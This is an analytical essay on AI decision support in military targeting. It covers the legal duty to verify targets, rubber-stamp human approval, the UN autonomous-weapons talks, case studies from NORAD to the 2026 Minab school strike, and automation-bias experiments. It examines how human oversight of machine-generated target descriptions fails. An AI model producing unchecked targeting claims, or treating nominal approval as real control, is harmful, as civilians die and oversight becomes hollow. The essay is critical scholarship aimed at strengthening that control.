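There is a good textual argument that information counts as available to a commander even if she never looked at it. The Galić formula separates the information available to a person from her use of it, so information can be available and unused. Article 57 also imposes a duty to seek information. If a commander may have to send a drone to look at a building when that is practicable, it would be odd if she could ignore what the drone had already recorded. Otherwise an operator could avoid responsibility by never looking. The ICRC takes a similar view of reliance on software in its comments on a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. Commanders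 must assess all available sources, according to the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, and someone who relies on one system's output alone to decide that an object is a lawful target is "unlikely to satisfy this obligation". The ICRC's opinion carries weight with governments and courts but does not bind them.

The opposing argument is that an operator who can open a file with one click still doesn't know what is in it. She would have to watch for up to forty minutes, and might not recognise what she saw. In a system that draws on 179 data sources, nearly everything is one click away. If that made everything reasonably available, a court could find some unread record after almost any mistaken strike and blame the person who hadn't read it, which is the kind of hindsight the standard exists to prevent.

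Armies also divide their work, and a commander may normally rely on an analyst who has watched the video. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", in the plural. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the same tribunal's prosecutor concluded that commanders must set up an effective intelligence system and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets, but have some discretion over which means to use. It added that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures don't necessarily show that they are inadequate. An army with a well-tested model could cite that passage in its defence.

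Whether recorded video counts as reasonably available probably depends on how much time there was and whether anyone else had watched it. Forty minutes of video is not reasonably available if a rocket launcher is about to fire. It does seem reasonably available for a planned strike on a building where people may live, when there is no immediate threat and no analyst has watched the recording.

The difficult cases are those in which the army itself caused the shortage of time. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent scarcity of time from induced scarcity. A nuclear missile usually arrives in less than thirty minutes, and the defender cannot extend that time. In Gaza, by contrast, the sources they cite described pressure from superiors to keep up with the software. If courts accepted induced scarcity as an excuse without question, an army could weaken its duty to verify simply by buying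 software that proposed targets faster.

Speed can still have a military justification, for example when an enemy is moving its launchers, and what is "feasible" depends partly on military circumstances. But the justification has to apply to the targets being struck, and a clinic's dish will usually still be there in an hour. The ICRC also notes, citing US Army guidance from 2016, that slowing down, which soldiers call tactical patience, is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. The people who set a pace of fourteen seconds per strike therefore have more to justify than the operator who works at that pace.

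An operator who should have opened the video but didn't may still not have committed a crime. The protocol treats an attack on civilians as a grave breach only if it is wilful. The Galić judges held that wilfulness includes recklessness but not negligence, and the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. An operator who trusted a model's description that was usually right was probably negligent at worst. One who knew that the model missed most civilians in haze, and still approved strikes in haze without looking, would be much closer to recklessness. In either case, the state may be responsible for the failure to verify.

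### Whether a rubber stamp makes a weapon autonomous

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012. Its January 2023 edition defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets an operator has selected, even if software finds, highlights and ranks those targets for her. One could argue that such a weapon is autonomous in practice if the operator approves whatever the software proposes and knows only what it shows her.

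On that definition, software that proposes the compound and waits for approval is part of a semi-autonomous system. Semi-autonomous systems are exempt from the approval by senior officials that most autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding. The directive requires both kinds to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to have interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. It does not require the operator to have seen the video or to be able to see it.

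The classic objection to such definitions comes from a 2016 briefing that Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote for Article 36, a British weapons-law organisation named after another article of the protocol. They wrote that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising human control in any substantive sense.

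UN negotiators' July 2024 draft definition of autonomous weapons would have addressed this objection, because it also covered weapons needing "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 (2024) welcomed the clause as a guard against loopholes and bad-faith interpretations. The clause was gone by December 2025. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the UN expert group's working draft, covered only systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Clicking "accept" seems to count as intervention under this definition, regardless of what the operator knows.

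Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes how the chair restored the disputed word "identify" to the definition and added a paragraph to address fears that the word would narrow it. The fear arises because the definition joins three tasks with "and", so a system has to perform all three to qualify. Software that only identifies and describes a target therefore falls outside the definition.

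The case for reclassifying rubber-stamped systems as autonomous weapons is that if the operator's approval adds no check on the facts, her presence makes no difference to anyone at the compound. A definition that counts her approval anyway would also let a state escape rules on autonomous weapons by adding an approval button.

Reclassifying a system as autonomous could greatly restrict what it may target. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Objects that are military only through their use can return to civilian use before the strike, as a bus does after carrying soldiers. A walled house used as a command post is also military only through its use, so the ICRC's rule would forbid the strike on it if the system counted as autonomous. The ICRC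 would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, which could affect a system like Lavender if its reviewers' approval were disregarded in classifying it.

The case against starts from the fact that the two kinds of user lack different knowledge. According to a passage that Article 36 quotes with approval, the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The operator at her screen knows which building she will hit and roughly when, but she lacks good grounds for believing that it is a command post. Limits on how long a weapon may operate, or over how wide an area, would not give her those grounds.

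Reviewers would also find it hard to apply a definition that depends on how carefully an operator reads a description, because the same system would change from semi-autonomous to autonomous on a busy night. Gunners have fired at coordinates for more than a century without seeing their targets, and nobody calls artillery autonomous. The comparison is imperfect because an observer has usually seen the gunner's target, while a machine's description may come from video that no person has watched.

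Reclassification could even weaken human control. Many states regard autonomous weapons as lawful if they comply with the laws of war. An army that accepted the new classification and passed the reviews it requires might conclude that the human operator causes unnecessary delay.

The clause on nominal input would have answered some of these objections, because reviewers can identify some kinds of nominal approval from the design. If the interface gives the operator no access to the video, or the planned pace allows fourteen seconds per strike, reviewers can tell before the system is fielded that she will be unable to check anything, however attentive she is. But if the system gives her the video and the time to watch it, her failure to watch it is better treated as a breach of the duty to verify than as a change in the kind of weapon.

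### What the proposals for decision support ask for

In its comments on decision support, the ICRC asks for much more than human approval. It calls for users who can understand and challenge the software's output, enough time to deliberate, and designs that allow the output to "be cross-checked against another source of information". Holland Michel's report explains that approval alone falls short because, when a system combines several steps of analysis into one output, the user may only be able to choose whether to trust the system. That choice gets harder as the system combines more steps.

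The operator could check the line against the video, but her second source could also be a report from another model that had processed the same frames and missed the same family. The ICRC does not rule out such a check, though its call for independent scrutiny suggests that it would want more.

*Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control over AI-based Systems* (Draper et al., 2025) presents the results of work on human control of AI by a group in NATO's research organisation. Members of the group have used a definition from a 2019 NATO paper by Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, in which control means being able to make "informed choices in sufficient time" to influence a system and its effects. Clicking "accept" without information or time is not control under this definition. But the definition doesn't specify what should inform the choice, so it doesn't require access to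 the underlying data.

Amoroso and colleagues cite the NATO report to support presenting output in formats that people can interpret, without irrelevant or excessive information. Forty minutes of raw video could easily be excessive, and much of it will be irrelevant, but a designer who cuts it down to the relevant part is again deciding what the operator will see.

The proposal for extended meaningful human control comes closest to requiring access. It builds on the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, under which people must be able to assess whether a weapon's operation is limited to lawful targets and to intervene if it isn't. Its rationale is that the main danger with decision support is software distorting what people believe about the situation, so it requires that people be able to assess whether the software's inferences are true.

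One account gives people three roles in the use of weapons, as moral agents, as bearers of responsibility and as a fail-safe that catches the machine's errors. The fail-safe role matters most for decision support. The account explains why this role often fails by citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat missing information as if it did not exist. This would make omissions especially dangerous, because a description such as "command post, no civilians observed" already seems complete.

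The proposal never mentions access to the underlying data, but it seems to imply it, because an operator can't tell from the sentence alone whether "no civilians observed" is true. A good test record for the model would not satisfy the requirement either, because it can't show whether the statement about this compound is true. Yet the proposed measures are interfaces that suit human limits, clear responsibilities and training in "reflective skepticism". An army could adopt all of these and still give the operator no data to check the description against.

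Their legal argument also goes beyond what the law clearly supports. They reason that because Lavender wrongly marked people in about 10 percent of cases, Israel accepted a "virtual certainty" of attacking people it had no right to attack, and so breached the rules on distinction and proportionality. But any large campaign will almost certainly hit some wrong targets, even if experienced analysts check every target by hand. The legal test is whether the attackers did everything feasible to avoid this. The reported twenty-second check is better evidence of a breach than the error rate, because a longer check might well have been feasible.

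Checking also takes time, as Amoroso and colleagues illustrate with nuclear early warning. Supporters hope that AI will detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to decide. But even a very accurate system could raise a false alarm, so people would have to check its warning, which could use up all the time saved. Amoroso and colleagues accept the slower pace and want their requirements in a treaty or, failing that, in national doctrine and military manuals.

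### The United Nations talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. Under the expert group's December 2025 draft, a human must assess legal obligations, particularly as they relate to the effects of the system's identification, selection and engagement functions. The draft also says states should test systems realistically, train their operators, reduce automation bias (people's tendency to defer to a machine) and provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".

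None of these requirements gives an operator a right to the underlying data. An interface that displays "command post, no civilians observed" in large letters is understandable, even if the operator can't see the video behind the claim. According to the ICRC's working paper, the July 2026 draft added that the operation of autonomous weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability could help if it let an operator follow a claim back to the video, but it could also mean only that investigators can reconstruct events after a strike.

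Article 36 (2025) had identified two major elements missing from the text, one of which was a clear requirement that users adequately understand a system and its likely effects. The December draft partly addressed this with provisions on testing and training. But understanding a system is different from knowing about a target. An operator who knew exactly how often the model misses civilians would still need the video to check whether it had missed any at this compound.

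In late August and early September 2026, the group met for the last time under its three-year mandate. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged delegates to keep the detailed measures on human control and to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". The UN's transcripts suggest this second request failed, because both the chair and the Turkish delegate later referred to "control and human judgment". Türkiye also stated for the record that such phrases create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct human control.

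Before the group adopted its report, the chair clarified that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. Read literally, this might include a targeting platform that could fire by itself if someone switched off the approval step, though he did not discuss that case. He also distinguished a group of targets that personnel "have themselves determined" from a category within which the system chooses. An operator who accepts a machine's proposal has formally determined the target, but on grounds that the machine supplied.

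The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing, according to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia welcomed the report but wanted states to decide for themselves what form human control should take.

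The treaty's members ended a five-day review conference in Geneva on 21 November. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the members agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Government experts now have two years to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called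 for negotiations a month earlier.

The mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons, so a system that waits for a person's approval will probably remain outside the new instrument unless the experts restore something like the clause on nominal input. Decision support was also a marginal topic at the September session. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event on 1 September about "Military AI Beyond Weapons" and the retreat from the word "meaningful".

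## What access to the underlying data did in past cases

The value of a right to see the video of the compound depends on how well the operator would interpret it, and in past cases access to the underlying data has had mixed results. Officers have recognised false alarms of nuclear attack by checking evidence beyond their computers' warnings. In Kabul, American forces watched an aid worker for about eight hours and still mistook him for a bomber.

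### How raw the data are

Every "raw feed" is raw only to a degree, because somebody decided where to point the camera and how far to zoom in, and electronics turned the light into pixels before anyone looked at it.

Suppose the drone's camera produces an image 1,920 pixels wide. If the image spans 400 metres of ground, each pixel covers about 21 centimetres, and a person seen from above is two or three pixels across. If the crew zooms in until the image spans 40 metres, the same person is about 24 pixels across, but the image covers only a hundredth of the ground and may leave out the rear gate. An operator who asks for the raw video gets only one of these images, so she misses either the detail or the surrounding ground.

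Compression removes more information. To fit video through a radio link, software usually sends a full frame now and then and only the changes in between. When the link is poor, fine detail is lost first, so a few pixels crossing a yard for four seconds can disappear. Many feeds also arrive with labels already on them. If the operator sees a yellow box marked "antenna" around the dish, she is seeing a model's interpretation along with the picture.

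Age matters as much as sharpness. A satellite photograph can be almost unprocessed and ten years old.

Checking data from an earlier stage can correct only the mistakes introduced after it. If the language model invented two guards, the list of detections will expose them. If the detection model mislabelled the dish, the operator needs the image. If the image was taken before the clinic was there, she needs a newer photograph.

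### Two false warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber force. Fighters took off. The aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war also took off, but the president was not on board.

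Officers then checked directly with the satellite and radar sites that supplied data to the computers. None had detected a missile, and the alarm was over in about six minutes. Congressional auditors reported in 1981 that test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning computers. Because the error arose after the sensors had sent their data, checking with the sensor sites exposed it at once. The officers in Colorado needed a way to get the evidence without going through the faulty computers, but they didn't have to interpret infrared signals themselves. Part of the check seems to have been asking a radar site what it had picked up.

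On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The accepted explanation is that the satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which resembled the exhaust of rising missiles. The error was in the sensor's own signal, so anyone who checked that signal might well have found a bright spot exactly where the computer reported a launch.

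Petrov did have some other evidence. He told the BBC in 2013 that a group of satellite radar operators had registered no missiles, but that under protocol they were a support service and he was supposed to rely on the computer's readout. Radars on Soviet soil couldn't detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, several minutes later. He reported a malfunction anyway, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The strength of the alarm also bothered him, because a real target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that anything could have passed them all in those circumstances.

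He later put the odds that the warning was real at about even, so he hadn't established that it was false. It is unclear how close the Soviet Union came to retaliating, since his superiors would probably have wanted confirmation from radar. He relied less on a close look at the data than on a firm idea of what an attack would look like, which the computer's report didn't fit.

### The radar track that contradicted the spoken reports

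On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system, tracked the aircraft correctly throughout. The tapes that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators examined show the airliner climbing steadily to about 12,000 feet, inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code.

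Captain Will Rogers, however, kept hearing from one of his crew that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as an attacker would. Another crew member had picked up a military code, probably from a plane still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both fighters and airliners. Someone said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged this, but a crewman who had checked a timetable had missed the flight.

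The airliner's true altitude was available in the same room, but the large displays in front of Rogers didn't show it. The small readouts that showed it gave only the current figure, so someone had to remember one number and compare it with the next to know whether the aircraft was climbing. A later explanation for the reports of a descent is that the system had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. If so, a crewman who looked up the old number would have seen the American aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

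Fogarty's explanation was that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The crew knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, which hadn't fired in its own defence. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

The USS Sides was also tracking the airliner. Its captain, David Carlson, said afterwards that he had judged the aircraft to be no threat but had wondered whether the better-equipped Vincennes had information he lacked. He had reached the right conclusion from a separate source, but doubted it because of the reputation of the Vincennes's software.

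### Eight hours of video over Kabul

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August, American drones followed one for about eight hours before a missile was fired at it, so lack of time can't explain the strike. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him in the courtyard of his home, along with nine members of his family, seven of them children.

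The watchers had video that accurately showed what Ahmadi did. He stopped at a building they believed was an Islamic State safe house, gave colleagues lifts and loaded heavy containers into the car. They thought the containers held explosives, but within two weeks The New York Times had found security-camera footage from his office that showed him filling containers with water.

Watching for longer can make a mistake like this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the watchers initially put the chance that a driver is a bomber at 10 percent. If they then see ten ordinary acts, such as picking up a passenger, and treat each as one and a half times as likely from a bomber as from anyone else, their estimate will rise to about 87 percent. If an aid worker is just as likely as a bomber to do all ten, the estimate should have stayed at 10 percent. White Corollas are among the most common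 cars in Kabul, so even the match with the intelligence report was weak evidence.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. When he reviewed the footage, he also saw a child entering the area about two minutes before the launch. He said the child was easy to miss in real time and that a viewer had to be looking to notice. CNN reported that the CIA warned of possible civilians only seconds before the missile hit.

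After the strike, military officials first cited a large second explosion as a sign that the car had held explosives, then concluded that a propane tank was the likelier cause. More video would have helped little, because the people watching already had eight hours of it. One of Said's recommendations was to consider a "red team", people whose job during a strike is to argue against the prevailing view.

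### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

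The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's parallel military. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the Pentagon's database of potential targets, still listed the building as military when it passed the target to Central Command, according to people who described the preliminary findings to The New York Times (2026). Early accounts disagreed about the label. In The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, one person said the record identified the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot nearby and couldn't tell whether the missiles had missed it or the intelligence was wrong.

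Unclassified data was enough to discover the mistake. The Post and its experts found from commercial satellite images that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016. The New York Times found that watchtowers near the building were gone, three entrances had opened to the public, the walls had been painted blue and pink, and a sports field had been marked out. A 2018 image in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* also showed play markings on the ground. The school had its own website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

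The pictures that targeting staff used were seven years old and did not show the school, according to a June New York Times report cited by NDTV. But by early 2019, seven years before the strike, the school's walls and football pitch were visible on commercial images. The pictures may have been older or coarser than the report suggests. Or the school may have been in them, and nobody recognised it because the site was listed in the file as military. In that case, newer pictures alone might not have been enough.

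### The note and the alerts

In 2019 at least one US intelligence analyst noticed the changes at Minab and logged them in a digital tool not connected to the main targeting database, and the old label stayed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits this finding to the Los Angeles Times, while several Indian outlets credit it to Bloomberg. The Decoder also mentions that the DIA was responding to Bloomberg, so the Los Angeles Times was probably carrying a Bloomberg story. The many articles about the 2019 entry therefore probably rest on one set of interviews, and their number adds little to the evidence for it.

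The targeting database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data were 10 or 20 years old. Each potential target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its record current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the school's record was probably the responsibility of either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff.

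The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says CNN's sources reported that the platform on which staff develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

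If this is right, the commanders had a reason to doubt the record, but a weak one, because the alerts concerned the age of the intelligence and apparently not what stood on the site. CNN's account refers to targets in Iran generally and does not say how many had alerts. If hundreds did, the alert on the school's record would not have made it stand out.

Checking all of them might still have been feasible. If comparing the picture in a target's file with a recent one takes ten minutes, a thousand targets would take 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for a team of 20. It would take longer in practice, because someone would have to find the recent pictures and some sites would need a second look. But there is no public evidence that the building had to be hit on the first morning.

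Current doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is still unknown whether Central Command carried it out. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that forces commonly relied on outdated imagery. But in his view, an image and the first intelligence on a target are "just the start" of a targeter's work.

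### What the staff expected of Maven

Bloomberg's later investigation drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. Its main claim about software is that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. After negotiations with Iran collapsed, more than 1,000 potential targets had to be assessed and approved within days. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped staff do work on target lists in minutes that used to take hours.

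Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the target's military classification remained high at every stage. But all five groups seem to have started from the same record, so their agreement added little to the judgment of any one group. The reviews would have been a strong safeguard if each had started from different evidence.

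Civilian-harm teams map who lives and works around a target and help compile the lists of schools and religious sites that forces must not strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one before the war, and officials told Bloomberg that no one on the team reviewed the Minab site.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This denial is compatible with the officials' account. If Palantir never undertook to check old records and the staff assumed that Maven did, the software could have worked as intended while nobody checked them. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

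*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites officials who defend the software. They say that reviewers who noticed an anomaly in the last 24 to 48 hours would normally send the target for computer-vision analysis, which compares satellite images for changes. That analysis could have found the new walls, but someone had to become suspicious before using it, and the staff in Bloomberg's account were waiting for software to alert them to anything suspicious.

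### Whether software or people made the mistake

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blame the human analysts who compiled the target lists. They argue that AI would probably not have made this error, because an internet search would have turned up the school. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not been on a target list long before Maven.

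Outdated records have led to such strikes before. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the databases still listed the embassy at its previous address. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". The case also resembles Minab in that an intelligence officer had doubted the target and telephoned colleagues about it before the strike.

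It is much less clear that AI would have prevented the strike. Software that compares images or searches the web could have helped only if somebody had run it on this target, and Maven was in use throughout. Albergotti also wrote in March, months before Bloomberg's sources described the reliance on Maven. People produced the false label, and later evidence suggests that trust in software helped it go uncorrected. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, blames the command. According to The Decoder, he told the Los Angeles Times that it had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

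No public evidence shows that a language model wrote a misleading description of the school. Military Times reports that Claude summarised documents, ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes, but the article doesn't connect Claude with any particular text about Minab. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

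Minab is still relevant to machine descriptions because "IRGC facility" was also a description. Reviewers passed it from one to the next without the evidence behind it, a process March and Simon described.

The Pentagon's report might settle some of this, but it was not public by mid-October 2026. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a version in April. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, and that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress have draft provisions to force the report's release. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a conclusion the White House dismissed.

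Apparently, nobody examined the underlying data after the strike either. Cohen's sources said that the DIA would normally review all the relevant imagery after such an event, but that by early July nobody had ordered it to. A US official told him that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Separate source consulted | Time to decide | Reason to doubt | Belief beforehand |
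|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Satellites and radar sites | About 6 minutes | None needed, since a check was routine | A surprise attack was unlikely |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Radar operators, with little official weight | Minutes | Only five missiles, and a suspiciously strong alarm | A real attack would be massive |
| Vincennes, 1988 | None that changed the decision | Under 4 minutes | A call that it might be an airliner | F-14s were nearby |
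| Kabul, 2021 | None in time | About 8 hours | Little that reached the decision-makers | A white Corolla would carry a bomb |
| Minab, 2026 | None reported | Days | Alerts about old intelligence | The site was military |

The time available explains less of the difference between these cases than one might expect. NORAD's officers needed six minutes to reach the right conclusion, while eight hours were not enough in Kabul. Extra time helps only if people use it to examine evidence that could prove them wrong. More time would certainly have helped Rogers, who was fighting gunboats as an aircraft approached, and taking more time at Minab would have done little harm.

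The existing belief probably matters more. In both nuclear cases, people started out thinking an attack was improbable, so a false alarm had to overcome their doubts. In the other three, they already expected a threat, and unclear evidence seemed to confirm it. Those expectations had some basis, since there were F-14s at Bandar Abbas and there had been a bombing in Kabul. Similarly, the operator at the compound has read "command post" before she opens the video, and she will look at the vans and the dish with those words in mind.

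A separate source can correct such a belief if the decision-maker hears it and takes it seriously. Carlson deferred to the Vincennes, the 2019 note stayed in its own system, and at Uruzgan the screeners' objection to the flanking theory never reached the ground commander. NORAD had the most dependable check because its officers checked the sensors routinely, whether or not they were suspicious. The change-detection software described to Albergotti ran only for reviewers who already had doubts.

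Five cases can't show how often access to the data helps, and these five are famous because they ended in disaster or nearly did. If an analyst opens a recent picture, notices a playground and takes the site off the target list, there is no investigation and probably no news story. Such corrections may be common, and leaving them out would make access look less useful than it is. Similarly, nobody hears about an operator who watches the video, misreads it and calls off a strike on a real command post.

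## Experiments in which people could check the data

Experiments can count people who checked the data, noticed the machine's mistake and refused to follow it, and who therefore never appear in a disaster inquiry. The researcher decides in advance when the machine will be wrong, so every participant faces the same false statement and has the same means of checking it. Some experiments also log which data each person opens, so researchers can distinguish people who never looked from those who looked and followed the machine anyway.

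### Opening the readings and following the aid

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran several experiments using a simulated spacecraft. Participants monitored a life-support system that kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. When something broke, an alarm went off and a software aid gave a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. The readings that would confirm or refute the diagnosis were on the same screen, but each stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, which revealed it for ten seconds. Two to four readings were usually enough to check a diagnosis.

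In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) review two of their group's experiments from 2008, each with 24 participants. Twenty-one percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one experiment, and 75 percent did in the other. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed, and only a minority of the people who had opened them all made the mistake.

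The 2012 experiments showed that looking at the data isn't always enough to catch an error. In the first, the researchers trained 56 engineering students for several hours, tested them, and gave 42 of them one of three versions of the diagnostic aid. The other 14 diagnosed every fault themselves. The researchers told the 42 that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. While the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, these students opened 93.5 percent of the readings they needed to check it. Then it gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 followed it. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault wasn't especially hard.

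Eleven of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis, and the students knew how to interpret them. The main difference was that students who caught the mistake spent more time on each reading than usual, while those who missed it spent as long as they did on a routine check. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at.

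The second experiment had 88 students. The simulation stopped as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the student was then asked what they had just seen.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 42 | 88 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Of these, had not opened every necessary reading | 7 | 6 |
| Of these, had opened every necessary reading | 11 | 5 |

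Four of the five students in the bottom right cell couldn't correctly report what they had looked at. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It was actually much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it.

These numbers are small, but Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, a shorter account of the second experiment, mentions earlier studies in which up to half of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to check it. If operators behave similarly, a log showing that an operator opened the video of the compound would not prove that she noticed the woman and the two children.

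### What people learn from a machine's mistakes

Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of their session. Only 2 of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 for whom it was the aid's first mistake. In the longer sessions, the students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. These students' trust in the aid slowly recovered as it got later diagnoses right, but they kept checking the readings.

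Experiencing one kind of mistake may not teach people to catch other kinds. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training and told the rest only that failures might occur. Participants who had experienced missed alarms were later better at noticing faults when the alarm stayed silent, but no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. By analogy, an operator who has caught the model calling a clinic a command post may learn to check its labels without learning to look for people it left out.

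The aid also helped the students considerably. In the first experiment, students who used it diagnosed nearly all of the 18 faults on which it was right, while students without it diagnosed about 91 percent. Including the one fault on which it was wrong, students with the aid were right about 98 percent of the time. If 43 percent of people followed the aid whenever it was wrong, as they did here, it would have to be wrong about one time in five before students did as well without it. This calculation counts every mistake equally, which is reasonable for repairs to a simulated valve but not for an operator who regards one mistaken strike as nine times as bad as one missed target.

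An older flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had a more discouraging result. Half of its 80 student volunteers flew with an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), their response rate was far below that of volunteers who relied only on the flight instruments.

### Targets without a marker

People can check a wrong diagnosis, but they have no claim to check when a machine leaves something unmarked. Yeh and Wickens (2001) studied this second case in *Display signaling in augmented reality*. Sixteen military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched the terrain for camouflaged targets. Cues on the display marked some of the targets and were correct either always or 75 percent of the time.

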